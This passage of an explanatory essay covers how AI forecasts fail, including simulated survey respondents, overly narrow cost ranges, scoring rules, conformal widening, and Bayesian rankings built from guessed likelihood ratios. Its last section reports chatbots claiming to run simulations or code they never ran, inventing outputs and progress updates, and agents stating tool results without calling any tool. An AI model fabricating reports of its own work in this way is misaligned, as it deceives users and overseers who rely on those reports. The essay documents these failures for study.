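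An effective sample size is also an average over many questions. Half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst, and nobody can be sure in advance whether it will do as badly on a new question.

### Combining simulated and real answers

The same measurements are a good reason to use simulations alongside real interviews. If a model's prediction is as accurate as r interviews, a researcher with n interviews can count it as r more, making the combined estimate as accurate as one from n + r interviews. Bang and colleagues found that 20 real interviews plus the models' predictions were about as accurate as 43 interviews. That is a large gain for a student who can afford only 20, but for a polling company with 1,000 interviews, even a model worth 49 people adds less than 5% to the effective sample size.

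Real survey results are even more useful inside the prompt. When Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the views of a subgroup, such as younger voters, its predictions were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of that group. Adding the result for the whole population to its prompt raised that number to 163. Without any model, an earlier poll that had asked the same question within the past five weeks was as accurate as a survey of 286 people.

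Hullman and colleagues distinguish this kind of combination from what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it without people on new questions. A good match on one task may not carry over to another. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, people rated headlines from their own political side as more accurate than those from the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 reproduced none of it. Simulations can also show effects that people don't, because even a tiny bias becomes statistically significant with enough simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

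They prefer statistical calibration, which uses real answers to correct the simulated ones. Suppose the railway's user interviews 200 real residents and 42% support the line, but the model's simulation of the same 200 people gives 50%. The user can subtract 8 points from the model's result for 100,000 residents. This removes the bias on average, but the correction depends on only 200 interviews. Unless the model predicts which residents will say yes, the corrected figure is no more certain than the interviews alone, which have a margin of error of almost 7 points.

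The gains so far have been small. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, so the simulated decisions added no more information than 1,275 human ones would have. Better models and correction methods may increase the gain, though people's answers are partly unpredictable even to someone who knows them well.

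Hullman and colleagues see more promise in using simulations before a study, to find confusing questions or choose which of many designs to try on people. The user in the railway example could ask the invented farmer and nurse what they would object to, and use their answers, which wouldn't need a margin of error, to write a better questionnaire for the real residents.

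## Percentile ranges that are too narrow

The railway forecast's cost range, $4.59 to $5.41 billion, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the errors were unrelated, when they share a cause. The poll of invented residents has the same weakness.

Suppose the language model divided the project into ten items, such as tunnels, track and stations, and guessed that each would cost $500 million on average, with a standard deviation of $100 million. If the costs vary independently, overruns on some items will tend to be partly offset by savings on others, and the standard deviation of the total is √10 × $100 million, or about $316 million. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so the forecast's range extends $405 million either side of $5 billion.

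In practice, a rise in wages or steel prices makes most of the items dearer at once. Correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 for costs that vary independently and 1 for costs that always move in step. If every pair of items has the same correlation r, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation, in millions of dollars) is

10 × 100² + 90 × r × 100²

where the 90 counts each of the 45 pairs twice. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is $742 million and the range is $4.05 to $5.95 billion. If 0.5 is right, the forecast's narrower range has only a 42% chance of containing the true cost. Even a correlation of 0.1 would lower the chance from 80% to 65%.

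A more detailed estimate can make the problem worse. Splitting the same project into 100 items of $50 million, each with a standard deviation of $10 million, gives a range of $4.87 to $5.13 billion if the costs are independent. The estimate looks more thorough and the range is less than a third as wide, even though the estimate contains no new information about the railway. With a correlation of 0.5 between the costs, the range is $4.09 to $5.91 billion, and splitting the project hardly changes it.

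The 0.5 correlation is also a guess, but leaving correlation out doesn't avoid guessing. Drawing each cost independently sets the correlation to zero, perhaps without the programmer noticing.

### Scoring a range

Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could reach 80% by giving four absurdly wide ranges for every absurdly narrow one. A good test therefore has to count width as well, and the usual choice is the Winkler interval score. For a range from l to u, it is

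(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside the range)

where α is the share of cases the range should miss, or 0.2 for an 80% range. Lower scores are better. With α at 0.2, each dollar by which the range misses costs as much as ten dollars of width.

Suppose the railway ends up costing $5.8 billion. The forecast's range scores 0.82 + 10 × 0.39 = 4.72, in billions, while the range with correlated costs contains the actual cost and scores its width, 1.90. If the railway had cost $5.2 billion, the scores would have been 0.82 and 1.90, so the narrow range would have had the better score. As with coverage, it takes many cases to tell which estimator is better.

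The factor of 2/α means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the percentiles they actually believe. Raising the upper end by a dollar always adds a dollar of width, and it reduces the penalty by ten dollars if the true cost is higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher cost is above one in ten, so a forecaster should stop at their 90th percentile. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

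### How often the ranges hold

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the 2025 silver shortage would be. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's stated training cutoff. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range.

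None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%.

Some of the questions may have been too easy. Of the three examples in the paper, one asks about the climate finance that rich countries had already pledged in November 2024, and another about the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025. A model that finds such a figure in an article can give a narrow range that contains it. Coverage on questions about future events could therefore be lower than these results suggest.

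Coverage also fell as the answers got larger. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale. The kind of question may also matter, since a large answer might be a country's exports and a small one the goals in a match.

More reasoning raised coverage for some models. In a version of the test with a short background note and no searching, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points. GPT-5.1 went from 77.1% at low effort to 78.4% at medium and 76.0% at high.

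*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from increasing effort when 11 models estimated 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. More effort widened the ranges but did not consistently improve coverage. The 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. Unclear questions may explain part of this shortfall, since models sometimes replied by asking what a question meant.

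In the news test, coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko caution that the extra searching may not have caused the difference, because models probably search more when a question is hard, and hard questions have lower coverage anyway.

A fairer comparison is to ask a model the same questions with and without search. Hobor and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 25 questions from each of four data sets. Search more than doubled the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, while GPT-5.2 seemed to improve. But they had deliberately chosen statistics that no published source states directly, so there was little for a search to find.

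Most people who ask a chatbot for a range don't specify a percentage. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% out of their instructions, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. GPT-5.1, asked for Montreal's population in 2027, gave an unrequested "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can tell whether ranges like this are too narrow, because "plausible" has no defined percentage.

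A range can also miss because it is in the wrong place, and then a better central estimate would help more than extra width. *CausalDS* (2026) separates the two faults in a test where 12 models estimated causal effects from data. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect 39% of the time. In about 72% of the misses, both the model's estimate and the middle of its range were within 25% of the true value, so the range was in roughly the right place but too narrow. The ranges contained the true effect 79% of the time with clean data and 29% of the time when the data had only poor substitutes for an important variable, so the models evidently didn't widen their ranges enough to allow for bad data.

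Newer models have done much better on at least one task. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies, mostly randomized experiments, and asked for 80% ranges for the results. It then compared the ranges with the results in papers released after the models' training cutoffs. For five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the actual results, compared with 65.3% for the older GPT-5.1. The models also gave wider ranges for results that were harder for them to predict.

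Good ranges were more likely here because the plans describe each study in detail, often including the number of participants, and the instructions told the models to allow for sampling error. The evidence is also weaker than 1,459 questions would suggest, because they came from only 36 papers (21 for GPT-6 Astra). Results within a paper can be surprising together, just as railway costs can rise together. Still, 80% ranges that contain the result about 80% of the time are an achievement, and they show that language models don't always give ranges that are too narrow.

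### Asking for 99%

In earlier work on small models, asking for a 99% range instead of an 80% range barely raised the chance that the range contained the true answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test made of rough-estimate questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pounds of ants live on Earth. The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges, and 64% for 99% ranges.

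The answer key has at least one mistake. It lists about 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the state's area is about 119,000 square kilometers and a penny's is 2.85 square centimeters, so the number is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A model with a good 99% range would be scored as a miss on this question. It would take a great many such errors to explain 65%, though.

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain why coverage stays flat. Suppose a model's knowledge implies a full distribution of possible answers. For each answer, the model uses only a slice of this distribution, at a random position, and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range covers 99% of the slice, which is 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% range covers 58.5%. Asking for a higher confidence level can never raise coverage above 65%, because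 the range stays within the slice.

If this is right, a user can recover the full distribution by asking many times. For an 80% range, the user collects 100 lower ends and takes roughly the tenth lowest, then collects 100 upper ends and takes roughly the tenth highest. Epstein and colleagues prove that this gives the correct percentiles as the number of requests grows, whatever the size of the slice. The proof assumes the tunnel, and the recovered percentiles are still only the model's own estimates.

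Another of their results fits the idea that models have more information about the tails than their ranges suggest. Building a range from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer, instead of asking it for a range, raised coverage at the 99% level from 64% to 90%.

Asking for several estimates in one reply is quicker, but the later estimates then depend on the earlier ones, as with the invented residents. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates. In one example, a model gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

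The format brought no general improvement across six model setups. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 gave a confirmed result, and the only effect large enough to matter by Jhang's threshold was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Jhang tested single numbers and probabilities, not ranges, but the results give no reason to treat the spread from 0.5% to 5% as a measured range rather than five more numbers from the same reply.

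### Growth that stops

A wide range can also fail if it covers the wrong values. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave up to 30 models the early part of a series with accelerating growth, such as cases in an epidemic, and asked for five percentiles of its later values. The more capable models tended to score worse on long-range forecasts.

The clearest evidence comes from 50 artificial epidemics. The models received 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In every series, a public health measure later cut transmission and cases fell. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.62, where −1 means that every stronger model did worse than every weaker one. For series that grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone didn't cause the problem. The stronger models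 had detected the accelerating growth and extended it too far.

The researchers found the same pattern in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, with a correlation of −0.59, but they treat this as only a rough indication because the sample is so small. They had also picked episodes in which the growth trend was known to have broken. For Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its forecast still followed the trend, with a median about seven million times too high.

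The measles data provide a fairer test because they include every suitable season in the American records from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 in all, regardless of severity. Stronger models did better when forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse at 16 weeks (−0.42).

For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, so the upper ends of their ranges were usually much too low. Stronger models set them higher, which improved coverage, but when growth stopped early, some of those upper ends were too high by enormous amounts.

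The scoring rule penalizes a 90th percentile forecast by 0.9 points for each case by which it is too low and 0.1 for each case by which it is too high. Suppose a model puts the 90th percentile at ten million cases and a quarantine stops the epidemic at 1,000. The penalty is about a million points, more than the total for a thousand forecasts that were each 1,000 cases too low. A few huge errors can therefore outweigh many small improvements. Whether the stronger models were worse depends partly on whether such overshoots matter as much to the user as they do in the score. They probably would to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare, unless the forecast was too high to be believed.

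Scoring forecasts on a yes-or-no question hides this failure. Merrill and colleagues converted percentile forecasts from a strategy game into the probability that each outcome would exceed a typical value. Stronger models scored better on these probabilities (+0.50) but worse on the full percentiles (−0.51). If cases stay below 5,000, a model that expected ten million gets the same penalty as one that expected 10,000 and was equally sure that cases would pass 5,000.

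Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. When given the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, stronger models did better again, perhaps partly because they recalled how the pandemic went. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about those countries and years.

A follow-up from the same institute, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how general the decline is. It tested 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game. Each game was replayed 1,000 times from the same point to find the range of possible outcomes. This time stronger models gave better percentiles (+0.59). They also did better on simulated epidemics when the report described the disease.

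The ranges in the game were still poor. Those that should have held 90% of the time held between 22% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. At one long horizon, outcomes passed the 75th percentile 55.8% of the time instead of 25%. None of the models beat a simple forecast that added the average change from the other games to the current value. (The models' errors don't always run toward overconfidence. On yes-or-no questions about rare events in a simulated city, they gave average probabilities of 5 to 30% when the true average was 1.5%.)

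### Widening a range by past errors

If a model's past ranges were too narrow, a user can widen the next one by an amount that would have fixed the earlier ones. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. Suppose the user in the railway example has the same model's 80% cost ranges for 19 earlier lines and knows what each line cost.

The user scores each line by how far its cost fell outside the range. A cost inside the range gets a negative score, equal in size to its distance from the nearer end. The user then sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest, takes the 16th, because 80% of (19 + 1) is 16, and moves both ends of the new range outward by that score. If the 16th score is $0.6 billion, a range of $4.59 to $5.41 billion becomes $3.99 to $6.01 billion.

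This works if the new line is exchangeable with the old ones, so that its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The widened range contains the cost if that score is no higher than the one the user picked, which has at least a 16 in 20 chance of happening. This holds whether or not the scores follow a bell curve, and however the model arrived at its range.

On the FermiEval questions, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level for every model Epstein and colleagues tried. At the 99% level, it also cut GPT-4o-mini's Winkler score, which penalizes both wide ranges and misses, from 238 to 109, so the better coverage more than made up for the extra width. However, correcting a 99% range requires at least 99 past cases, and few people have data on that many comparable railways.

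Adding the same $0.6 billion to every range would also be absurd for a footbridge. Hobor and colleagues avoid this by making the correction proportional to the width of the model's original range, which brought coverage near 95% in most of their groups. Their formula extends the new range by two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it becomes four to ten times as wide, although they report two to five times. At four times its width, the railway range would run from about $3.4 billion to $6.6 billion.

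The hardest condition to meet is exchangeability. The model's training data may include the costs of the 19 earlier lines. If so, its ranges for those lines would be better than its range for an unbuilt one, and the correction would be too small. The correction would also be too small if the government moved the route of the new line but had never moved the route of an earlier one.

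## Bayesian rankings built from guessed probabilities

The railway forecast ranks two causes of delay, with land purchase at 90.6% and tunnelling at 9.4%. A language model can produce a ranking like this with Bayes' rule, which the lamp's owner used to compare a dead bulb with a power cut. For two hypotheses, A and B, the rule is

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = P(A) / P(B) × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

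where the vertical bar means "given". In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With several pieces of evidence, the forecaster multiplies by a ratio for each. To rank a longer list, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihoods, divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%, and sorts the results.

Suppose the language model starts with a 37.5% chance that land purchase will be the main cause of delay and a 62.5% chance that tunnelling will, which makes the prior odds 0.6. It then searches the web and finds four news reports of landowners refusing to sell. It guesses that each report is twice as probable if land purchase is the main cause as if tunnelling is. The posterior odds are

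0.6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 9.6

and 9.6 / 10.6 is 90.6%.

The prior odds and all four ratios are guesses. Even a ratio of 2 may be too high, because local newspapers might prefer a story about a stubborn farmer to one about ground surveys, whatever delays the line. If each report is only 1.1 times as probable under land purchase, the odds are 0.6 × 1.1⁴, or about 0.88. Land purchase then gets 46.8% and tunnelling moves into first place. The order reverses at a ratio of about 1.14, and it's hard to see how anybody could tell 1.1 from 1.2 by reading four articles.

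Small errors in the ratios multiply. If the model overstates each of the four by 25%, it overstates the odds by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. With ten reports, the factor would be about 9.3. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a model that overstates one ratio because of a general impression about land disputes will probably overstate the others too.

### Evidence counted more than once

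Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one allows for the reports before it. The second ratio should compare how probable the second report is under each cause, given the first report. A newspaper that reprints the first report will print the same words whichever cause is the main one, so the ratio for the reprint is 1. If all four reports repeat one original, the posterior odds are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and land purchase gets a probability of 54.5%.

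Reports can also overlap without being copies. Four reporters might each interview the same lawyer, who may be wrong, and each might misunderstand something. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports such overlapping reports are equivalent to when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent, as 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and as one if the reports always match. With a correlation of 0.3, the same method reduces the railway's combined ratio from 16 to about 3.3 and puts land purchase at 67%.

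*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most of the outlets shared a news agency, an owner or a syndicated column. The true share of articles with copies is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' partners were missing from it. The matching software also relies on similar wording. When three language models each reworded the same 200 articles, it matched none of the rewrites to their originals.

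The researchers then asked four language models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. When the prompt included one news report of the claim, a fairly small model called phi4 accepted 21% of them. With three identical copies from different outlets, it accepted 90%, and adding a note that all three came from one wire story lowered this only slightly, to 82%. It accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

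Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one report and 76% with three copies, a rise that could be due to chance. With the note, it accepted none. This is also odd, because three honestly labeled copies were less convincing than one unlabeled report.

Newer models can handle overlapping evidence almost perfectly when they know how much it overlaps. In the main test by Shao and colleagues, the prompt contained six reports from two sources and every number needed to work out the overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in all but three of 5,952 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning turned off, did worse, treating three reports that were certain to match as 2.9 independent ones.

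News articles don't come with a stated correlation. When the researchers described the overlap only in words, Opus 5.5 came that close in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Nobody could reliably get the exact answer from a verbal description, so this isn't a failure of reasoning. But a model that has found four articles about a railway usually has even less information about how they overlap.

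Telling the model to use only the first report from each source helps only if the user already has some idea how much the reports overlap and how badly the model double-counts. For Haiku 5.5, this instruction cut the typical error from 18 percentage points to 3 when the reports always matched, but raised it from 12 to 21 when they were independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered the questions with independent reports almost exactly right without the instruction, but were typically off by 21 points with it.

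A model may also recognise that two papers report the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.5 a paper from a trial of a migraine drug and asked which of two further papers reported a separate trial. It chose correctly all ten times. When they asked it in new conversations to assess the evidence for the drug, it marked the second paper from the original trial as independent confirmation all five times.

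The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. On two later topics, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five attempts, but never after the researchers added trial identifiers and told it to group the papers by trial. The researchers tested only a few topics, and the marks don't show how much extra confidence the model drew from the repeated trial.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap when two sources disagreed and the prompt gave each one's track record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the track records had no net effect on which source it sided with. With GPT-6 Sol, the swap reversed every choice. The disputes had no single correct answer, so the test measured how track records influenced the models' choices, not whether those choices were accurate. A model may correctly describe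 a source as unreliable in a forecast without giving it any less weight.

Some forecasting systems discount all their evidence as a precaution. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) can raise each likelihood to a power below 1. A power of one half would lower the railway's 90.6% to 70.6%, but someone has to choose that power.

### Causes missing from the list

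The railway's two percentages add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for other causes, such as a lawsuit, late delivery of the trains or a shortage of money. Suppose the model adds a shortage of money with a prior of 40% and shrinks the other two priors in proportion, to 22.5% for land purchase and 37.5% for tunnelling. A company short of money might offer landowners too little, so the four reports could be as probable under this cause as under land purchase. The updated probabilities are then 34.7% for land purchase, 3.6% for tunnelling and 61.7% for the shortage of money.

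Land purchase is still 9.6 times as probable as tunnelling, because adding a third cause doesn't change the odds between the first two. It can greatly change their percentages, though. If the language model had compared only these two causes, it would have been safer to call land purchase "about ten times as likely as tunnelling" than to give it a probability of 90.6%, but that claim would still depend on the guessed ratios.

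*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) addresses missing hypotheses in a game of 20 questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal. No list can include every animal, so the program keeps a short list and divides all the probability among the animals on it. If the answer is a pangolin and the list omits it, the probabilities still add up to 100%. The program can recover because it revises the list after every question, but someone who asks a chatbot once for the likely causes of a delay gets only the first list.

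### Where the ratios come from

The language model may have started from an impression that land purchase was the bigger risk and chosen ratios to match, although a reader will naturally assume that it chose the ratios first and then worked out what they implied. Ratios can be chosen to support almost any conclusion. Four ratios of 1.5 would give land purchase 75%, four of 1.1 would put tunnelling first, and none of these numbers would look strange in a forecast. Doing the multiplication in a program ensures that the 90.6% follows from the ratios, but the ratios themselves may still not have come from the articles.

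Researchers have studied whether written reasoning determines a model's answer, though mostly on other kinds of question. One method is to alter a written step and let the model continue. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), someone with five apples buys three more, and the researchers change the three to a seven. The model may ignore the change and answer 8, point out and correct the mistake, or carry it through and answer 12. If it ignores the change, the written step evidently wasn't producing the answer. The study concludes that the role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty, so results from easy sums may not apply to forecasts.

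Another method is to remove evidence and check whether the written reasoning changes along with the forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this with a small forecasting model of 8 billion parameters. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change accordingly. When the researchers added misleading evidence, it influenced the model without showing up in the reasoning only 2.9% of the time.

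*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) had models forecast events they might already know about from training, while pretending not to know. Models with extensive training in reasoning produced the forecasts that differed most from those made in real ignorance, even though their written reasoning showed the fewest signs of leaked knowledge. The study suggests that this training teaches models to justify predictions rather than derive them, but a model could also use leaked knowledge without having settled on an answer before it starts writing.

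A model can also rely on probabilities that it never writes down. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined a small model trained to copy the flight recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which it matched 84% of the time. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of a traveller's tastes, its recommendations partly followed the change, although no single layer or word position accounted for the effect.

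None of these studies tested a ranking like the railway's. They are good reason not to assume that four written ratios explain the answer below them, but they can't show how often such ratios only justify an answer already reached.

### How well models apply the rule

Even a model with sound priors and likelihoods has to combine them correctly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. In one example, the researchers record the probabilities a model assigns to William Shakespeare and Jane Austen as completions of "My favourite author is". They then insert a sentence about liking "social observers" and record the probabilities again. By Bayes' rule, the odds should change by the likelihood ratio, which the researchers get from the probability the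 model assigns to the words "social observers" after each author's name.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual changes, both on a logarithmic scale, across 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and context. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Larger models generally scored higher, and the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

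Every model tested changed its probabilities too little, which can happen even when the correlation is high. In the models with published figures, the slope of actual against expected changes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, where perfect updating would give 1. At a slope of 0.48, the railway's combined ratio of 16 would multiply the odds by only about 3.8. The researchers suspect the changes were too small partly because the evidence phrases were much less probable than the names. They tested only models without chat training, so chatbots may behave differently.

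Telling chatbots to use Bayesian reasoning can make their forecasts more extreme. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared 37 special instructions with a plain request for a probability, using 100 yes-or-no questions and four models that predate reasoning training. With an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, the forecasts were an average of 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request.

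It also made them less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), rose by 0.03. That was a large loss, because these models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The only other instruction with a clear effect was also harmful. The study doesn't identify the cause, but overstated ratios and double-counted evidence would both push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

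Reasoning models are much better at the calculation. Filbry and colleagues built an artificial laboratory with eight invented classes of protein. The prompt stated the prior for each class and every probability needed to interpret the experiments. Without reasoning, all five models did far worse than an exact Bayesian calculator. The final probability they gave the true class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than the calculator's.

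The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posteriors when it was turned on. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified the proteins as well as the exact calculator did. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version with no simple formula for the likelihoods, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as the calculator once it could write and run code.

So a user can reasonably expect a current reasoning model to calculate 90.6% correctly from the railway's priors and ratios. But the laboratory test supplied correct priors and likelihoods, while the railway's model had to make them up, and correct arithmetic does not show that those made-up probabilities are right.

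*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat an experiment in which the inputs are also guesses. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that each is the doctor, then estimates again after being told that one of them recently performed surgery. Either before or after these questions, it also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

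In at least 99% of the sessions, the models answered that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Dividing by zero gives an infinite likelihood ratio, so the posterior is 100% whatever the prior. In the railway forecast, a single report that the model assigned a probability of 0% under tunnelling would put land purchase at 100%, and no number of later reports about bad rock could lower that figure.

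The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers about the same two people. When Claude estimated the percentages of doctors and nurses first, it had already written down the zero by the time it gave a posterior, and that posterior was 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated the percentages last, its median posterior was 95%.

Vitali and Banaji were mainly interested in how the models judged other people. In a second experiment, the models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about somebody who thought that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1. The researchers call this hypocrisy, because the models had just based their own answers on how many men and women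 work in a profession. But if no nurse performs surgery, both people are certainly doctors, so the statement is wrong. The low ratings for accuracy, at least, are consistent with the zeros from the first experiment.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o's posteriors tended to be below 100%, the value Bayes' rule gives from its own answers. That is an error under Bayes' rule, but the people in the original study generally thought that some nurses do perform surgery. If they were right, the error brought GPT-4o's posteriors closer to the truth than correct arithmetic would have.

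## Reported numbers with no run behind them, or the wrong one

We have so far assumed that the language model ran its railway simulation and reported the right result. But it may have written 63.3% without running anything. It may have run all three versions of the simulation, which give 52%, 63% and 89%, and reported the 89% from overlapping stages as the chance for stages built in sequence. Or it may have run one version and added a figure from memory, such as the usual delay to a tunnel, which a reader would mistake for another result of the simulation.

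A complete record of the work would expose all of these errors, but users often have no record.

### Simulations that never ran

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a ChatGPT subscriber describes asking GPT-4o about fluid dynamics equations. The chatbot offered to run simulations that would take 10 to 20 days. It gave progress updates and preliminary conclusions, then announced that the results were complete, with tables and charts. After more than a week of supposed double-checking, it wrote that it couldn't run the simulations.

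Another user in the thread reports the same experience with a Monte Carlo simulation. The chatbot said it was writing the code, starting the simulation and evaluating the results, and the results looked plausible. It took long questioning before the chatbot wrote that it could do none of this. The Monte Carlo report is undated, though one reply in the thread lists dates in late October 2024. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers and can't show how often this happened.

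Chat logs contain similar exchanges. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot had no tools, so it could only guess what a program would print. One user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. It wrote a program, followed by an "output" with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but they include a 6 and a 14 that weren't on the list.

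Another user, playing a chess-like game, asked for a random number from 1 to 8, and the chatbot replied that the random function had returned 3. When the user kept asking where the numbers came from, the chatbot called them "purely hypothetical examples".

In 84 conversations, users asked the chatbot to run code or give its output. The chatbot explicitly corrected them in about 36% of these. Not all the other replies were made up. Some were hedged, and the chatbot may well have guessed the output correctly when the code was short and simple.

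Chatbots have since become able to run code. OpenAI added a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as the default. According to a reply in the forum thread, programs could run for up to 60 seconds. That was too short for a fluid dynamics simulation that takes weeks, but a program can simulate 10,000 railway schedules in a fraction of a second. The user with the Monte Carlo simulation may therefore have been using a chatbot that could have run it.

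Models don't always use the tools they have. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs) with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agents reported a tool's result without having used any tool.

In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model used no tool, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The surrounding software gave priority to the answer and stopped without running the request, so any result in the answer was only the model's prediction. Replacing this setup with a standard function-calling interface raised the share of runs in which one model, Qwen2.5-14B, called a tool from 61% to 93.5%.

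In a small follow-up with real tools, including a Python interpreter, models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 11.6% of runs. The models are old, and the rates depend too much on the software to apply to current chatbots. But the same thing could happen in any system that lets a model finish its answer before the program has run.

### Real results in the wrong place

By 2026, agents could work on experiments for hours and save the results, so asking which run a number came from had become more useful. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 papers four times, and only 21 passed its integrity checks.

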